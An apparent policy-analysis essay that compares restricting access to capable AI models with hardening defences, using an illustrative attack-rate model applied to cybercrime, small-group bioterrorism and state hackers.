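A rehearsal is of little use if nobody pays for the improvements that officials recommend afterward. In 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans couldn't cope with a severe one. The government had acted on only some of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. By contrast, after an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country made it easier to approve new tests quickly.

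Controls may make defenders less likely to harden by making attacks rarer. Suppose a company suffers a serious attack every two years on average and its directors remember attacks for five years. The chance that they remember none is 8%. A control with an R of 10 raises that chance to 78%. A smaller security budget would then be reasonable because the risk has fallen, but directors who remember no attacks may cut it almost to nothing.

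Homeowners may also protect themselves less as memories of a disaster fade. The number of new flood insurance policies in the United States rose by 53% in the year after Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, but was back to its earlier level by 2008. *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) reports that only 17% of homeowners in the area that Hurricane Harvey devastated in 2017 had flood insurance. Some of them may have expected the government to pay for the damage, so forgetting is not the only possible explanation.

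People seem to make better decisions about rare losses when they know the odds. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, ran an online experiment in which participants decided over many periods whether to insure against a hurricane. They knew its probability and cost, and knew that neither would change. About 63% behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and didn't simply react to whether a storm had just hit. Company directors rarely have such numbers. A regulator or insurer could supply some of them by testing each company with the same simulated attack every year and giving the board the result, so that the board can base its security budget on measured risk instead of on how recently the company was broken into.

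## Tenfold and hundredfold controls compared in one model

The control, the selection of stronger attackers and the hardening all affect the same attack rate, so we can compare them in one calculation. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable actors without a control (N) | 1,000 | Assumption |
| Per-actor risk (p) | 1% a year | Assumption |
| Attack rate without a control (λ) | 10 a year | N × p |
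| Reduction factor (R) | 10 or 100 | Round numbers, not measurements |
| Selection multiplier (k) | 4 | Rounded from the 4.3 estimated for trusted access |
| Hardening factor (F), the number of times hardening divides p | 10 | Assumption |

The calculation also assumes that attackers act independently, that every successful attack does the same damage, that hardening works equally well against everyone, and that all the measures last the whole year. Because damage is the same for every success, k can affect expected harm only by changing the chance of success. The tenfold control therefore leaves 100 actors and the hundredfold control leaves ten, each with a p of 4%.

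remaining attack rate = λ × k ÷ (R × F)

R and k are both 1 if there is no control, and F is 1 if there is no hardening. The chance of at least one attack follows from the saturation formula, 1 − e^(−λ), with the remaining rate in place of λ.

| Policy | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one | Total harm (index) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 99.995% | 100 |
| Tenfold control | 4 | 98% | 40 |
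| Hundredfold control | 0.4 | 33% | 4 |
| Hardening | 1 | 63% | 10 |
| Tenfold control and hardening | 0.4 | 33% | 4 |
| Hundredfold control and hardening | 0.04 | 4% | 0.4 |

### Why chance and total harm can favour different policies

The tenfold control reduces harm by 60% but lowers the chance of an attack by only about two percentage points, so on its own it helps far more against ransomware than against a single irreversible catastrophe.

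The choice between measuring expected harm and measuring the chance of at least one attack matters most when deciding whether to harden after a control is in place. Hardening prevents 90 units of expected harm with no control, 36 after a tenfold control and 3.6 after a hundredfold one. If it costs the equivalent of ten units a year, it is a waste of money after the hundredfold control. But it lowers the chance of at least one attack by 37, 65 and 29 percentage points in the same three cases. If a single attack would be catastrophic, hardening is therefore worth nearly as much after the hundredfold control as with no control.

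Which single control is better can even depend on whether we compare the chance of at least one attack or total harm, if k raises the damage per success instead of the success rate. In Anterola and colleagues' figures for cybercrime, the attempts that remain under trusted access succeed about 13% of the time, compared with 12% under public access, but each success does four times the damage. If the same were true of the actors here, a control with an R of 20 would leave 0.5 attacks a year and a 39% chance of at least one, compared with 63% under hardening. Total harm would still be 20 on the index, twice what hardening leaves.

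### The break-even rule

Used alone, the control leaves λ × k ÷ R attacks a year, and hardening leaves λ ÷ F. The control does more when

λ × k ÷ R < λ ÷ F

and λ cancels, leaving

R ÷ k > F

With a k of 4 and a tenfold hardening effect, a control does better than hardening only if R exceeds 40. Hardening therefore does better than the tenfold control, for which R ÷ k is 2.5, and worse than the hundredfold one, for which it is 25. The rule is useful because it doesn't require the number of attackers or their chance of success, which are the least certain inputs.

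The rule ranks effects and does not account for costs. The hundredfold control prevents only six more units of harm than hardening, so if it costs over six units more, hardening is the better choice against harm that adds up.

If a share u of the harm comes from people whom the control doesn't affect, at least that share remains, so R ÷ k can't exceed 1 ÷ u. If u is more than a tenth, even the strictest control reduces harm less than tenfold.

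The evidence on real controls doesn't support an R near 40. The nuclear record suggests an R of 2 to 5, and the best tests of AI safeguards are compatible with anything from 1 to 16. But the tenfold hardening effect isn't based on measurement either. If hardening only halved p, a control with an R above 8 would reduce expected harm more than hardening would.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table gives expected attacks per year after each change. In the starting case, the hundredfold control is the best single measure, followed by hardening and then the tenfold control.

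| Change (illustrative) | Tenfold control | Hundredfold control | Hardening | Tenfold and hardening | Hundredfold and hardening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Better attribution halves p under the control | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Fewer attacks halve what hardening achieves | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Survivors resist hardening | 4 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2 | 0.2 |
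| Control lasts one year in ten (ten-year average) | 9.4 | 9.04 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.904 |
| k grows with R | 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

If easier attribution among fewer suspects deters half of the remaining attacks, the control's effect doubles and the break-even R falls from 40 to 20. The ranking stays the same because the tenfold control still leaves twice as many attacks as hardening does.

Defenders who face fewer attacks get less practice and may harden their systems less well. Suppose that under a control, hardening cuts p fivefold instead of tenfold. This doesn't affect either measure used alone, but adding a tenfold control to hardening would then lower the chance of an attack only from 63% to 55%, which leaves little reason to add it. Adding a control to hardening helps only if R ÷ k exceeds the factor by which the control weakens the hardening. For the tenfold control, R ÷ k is 2.5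 and that factor is 2. On the learning curve used earlier, a hundredfold control would weaken hardening about 4.4-fold, but its R ÷ k is 25, well above that factor.

Controls can also weaken hardening by taking tools away from defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) lists limits that a developer can place on a model, such as caps on how fast customers can use it and how much text it handles at once, and restrictions on retraining it. The paper warns that limiting a model's general abilities also makes it less useful for legitimate defence. It proposes lifting particular limits for defenders who ask and can justify the need.

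Patches and filters are often least effective against the people who get past a control. Suppose hardening only halves p for the 100 actors who would survive the tenfold control. Those 100 would cause four of the ten attacks without any control, so hardening alone now leaves 2 of their attacks and 0.6 of everyone else's. That total of 2.6 is still lower than the 4 left by the tenfold control, but a control now needs an R of only about 15 to do better than hardening. The tenfold control would leave fewer attacks than hardening only if hardening cut the survivors' p by less than about 15%. The change matters more when the two are combined. When hardening worked equally well on everyone, adding it to a tenfold control left as many attacks as the hundredfold control, but now the combination leaves five times as many.

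With no measures, there would be 100 attacks over ten years. If the hundredfold control ends after one year, it prevents 9.6 of them, while lasting hardening prevents 90, so hardening now prevents more than the control. The control would have to last about nine years and four months to prevent as many attacks as the hardening.

There is some reason to expect AI controls to be short-lived. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that by 30 April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AISI had reported on a second developer's model that scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. That model also completed the 32-step simulation in two of ten attempts. But its developer, OpenAI, did not release its weights and also restricted its hacking abilities, so the control on Mythos Preview didn't become worthless within a month.

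The comparison also understates the control's benefit if hardening takes time. If defenders need a year to finish, ten attacks would happen in the first year and nine over the next nine years, 19 in total. A hundredfold control that covers only the first year would lower the total to 9.4.

If k grows with R, so that each tenfold cut in actors multiplies k by four, the hundredfold control has a k of 16 and an R ÷ k of 6.25. Hardening then reduces expected harm more than this control does, so the ranking reverses again. A control would need an R of about 330 to match hardening.

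### High-volume cybercrime

Total harm is the right measure for ransomware and fraud, because at least one attack is certain under any policy. For the harm that AI adds, Anterola and colleagues' guesses give trusted access an R ÷ k of about 215, far more than any hardening could match. But they also put cybercrime without AI at $500 billion a year, which controls on AI don't reduce. When both kinds of harm are included, for a total of $567.9 billion, trusted access has an R ÷ k of only 1.14.

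Hardening would therefore do more if it cut losses on every route by 12%. If weaker models are already public, restricting only a model as capable as Mythos Preview prevents at most $18 billion, and a 3% cut from hardening would be enough. A 12% cut seems achievable for phishing and simple malware. Anterola and colleagues point out that large providers see attacks across all their customers, which no single attacker does. A mail company that learns to recognise one fraudulent message can block it for all its users.

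Hardening may also reduce the number of attempts, which F leaves out. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a game in which the defender chooses how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, and the attacker then decides whether attacking is still profitable. When either finding or repairing flaws is cheap enough, the defender does best by spending until attacks are no longer profitable and stop. When both are more expensive, the defender still spends but attacks continue. In one such case, spending cuts the expected time that a system stays compromised from 0.5 to about 0.2 units, a factor of roughly 2.5. This is a mathematical result without field data, but its assumption that attackers follow profit fits criminals better than anyone else in this comparison.

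The control is still worth keeping, because it prevents about $67.6 billion of harm a year and checking customers' identities probably costs far less. But a government that could do only one should choose hardening.

### A rare mass-casualty attack by a small group

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives enough numbers to work out R and k for individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He considers AI that lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. In this scenario, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%.

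A control that completely undid this change would have an R of 11 but would cut the risk only sevenfold, so k is about 1.6. The medians of six subject-matter experts who reviewed the estimates imply an R of 4.7, a threefold cut in risk and again a k of about 1.6. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had already read a draft of his reasoning. The estimates are also very uncertain, with his 90% interval for the yearly risk with AI running from 0.15% to almost 13%.

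k is above 1 because trained biologists can attack without AI, and Righetti assumes that those with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. It would be between 2 and 3 if he didn't also assume that AI doubles the graduates' willingness to try, by improving their prospects of success. A control that takes the AI away then removes some of the motive as well.

At these risks saturation hardly matters, so the same policy is best whether we measure the chance of an attack or total harm. Hardening does more than a perfect control on AI only if it cuts p more than three- to sevenfold. The controls that experts considered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* would cut total risk about threefold, so hardening that cut p fourfold would do more.

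If clean air, masks and vaccines halve p every three years, a sevenfold cut takes more than eight years, and the control is the better measure until then. Over a full decade, which measure is better depends on how long the control lasts. Halving p every three years would leave 39% of the attacks otherwise expected in the decade, while a sevenfold control that ended after one year would leave 91%. The control would need to last about seven years to do as well, much longer than any free model has taken to catch up.

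A control can also have an R of 1 and still be valuable. Righetti's worst scenario adds AI that helps discover new viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic would be deadlier. Withholding only that ability would exclude nobody from attacking, but it would cut expected deaths almost fourfold, for a k of 0.27. This is a good argument for guarding a few especially dangerous abilities more strictly than general laboratory help.

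### A state that the control barely touches

A government can get around most controls on AI, and it may not need a leading model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that governments could use classified data and tools to keep a lead in offensive hacking without leading in AI overall. Against such an actor, R is close to 1, and even slightly effective hardening reduces expected harm more than the control does.

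Anterola and colleagues' figures are extreme on this point. They estimate that state-level attacks cause $30 billion of harm a year without AI and that a public model adds about $10 million, because they assume that such attacks depend on rare access to targets, long-term stealth and strategic intent, which a model doesn't provide. Hardening would then do more than a perfect control if it cut the harm from states by one part in 3,000. That assumption may not hold for newer models, but even if the added harm were a hundred times larger, a 4% cut would be enough.

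State attacks also limit how much a control on everyone else can reduce the total risk. Suppose a state adds 0.4 attacks a year to the ten in the starting case, and hardening only halves its p. With both the hundredfold control and hardening in place, the chance of at least one attack is 21%, compared with 4% without the state, and the state causes five-sixths of the remaining attacks. Making the control ten times stricter lowers the chance only to 18%. Under the original hundredfold control, hardening that cut the state's p to a third instead of a half would lower the chance to 16%, and deterring half of the state's attempts would lower it to 13%.
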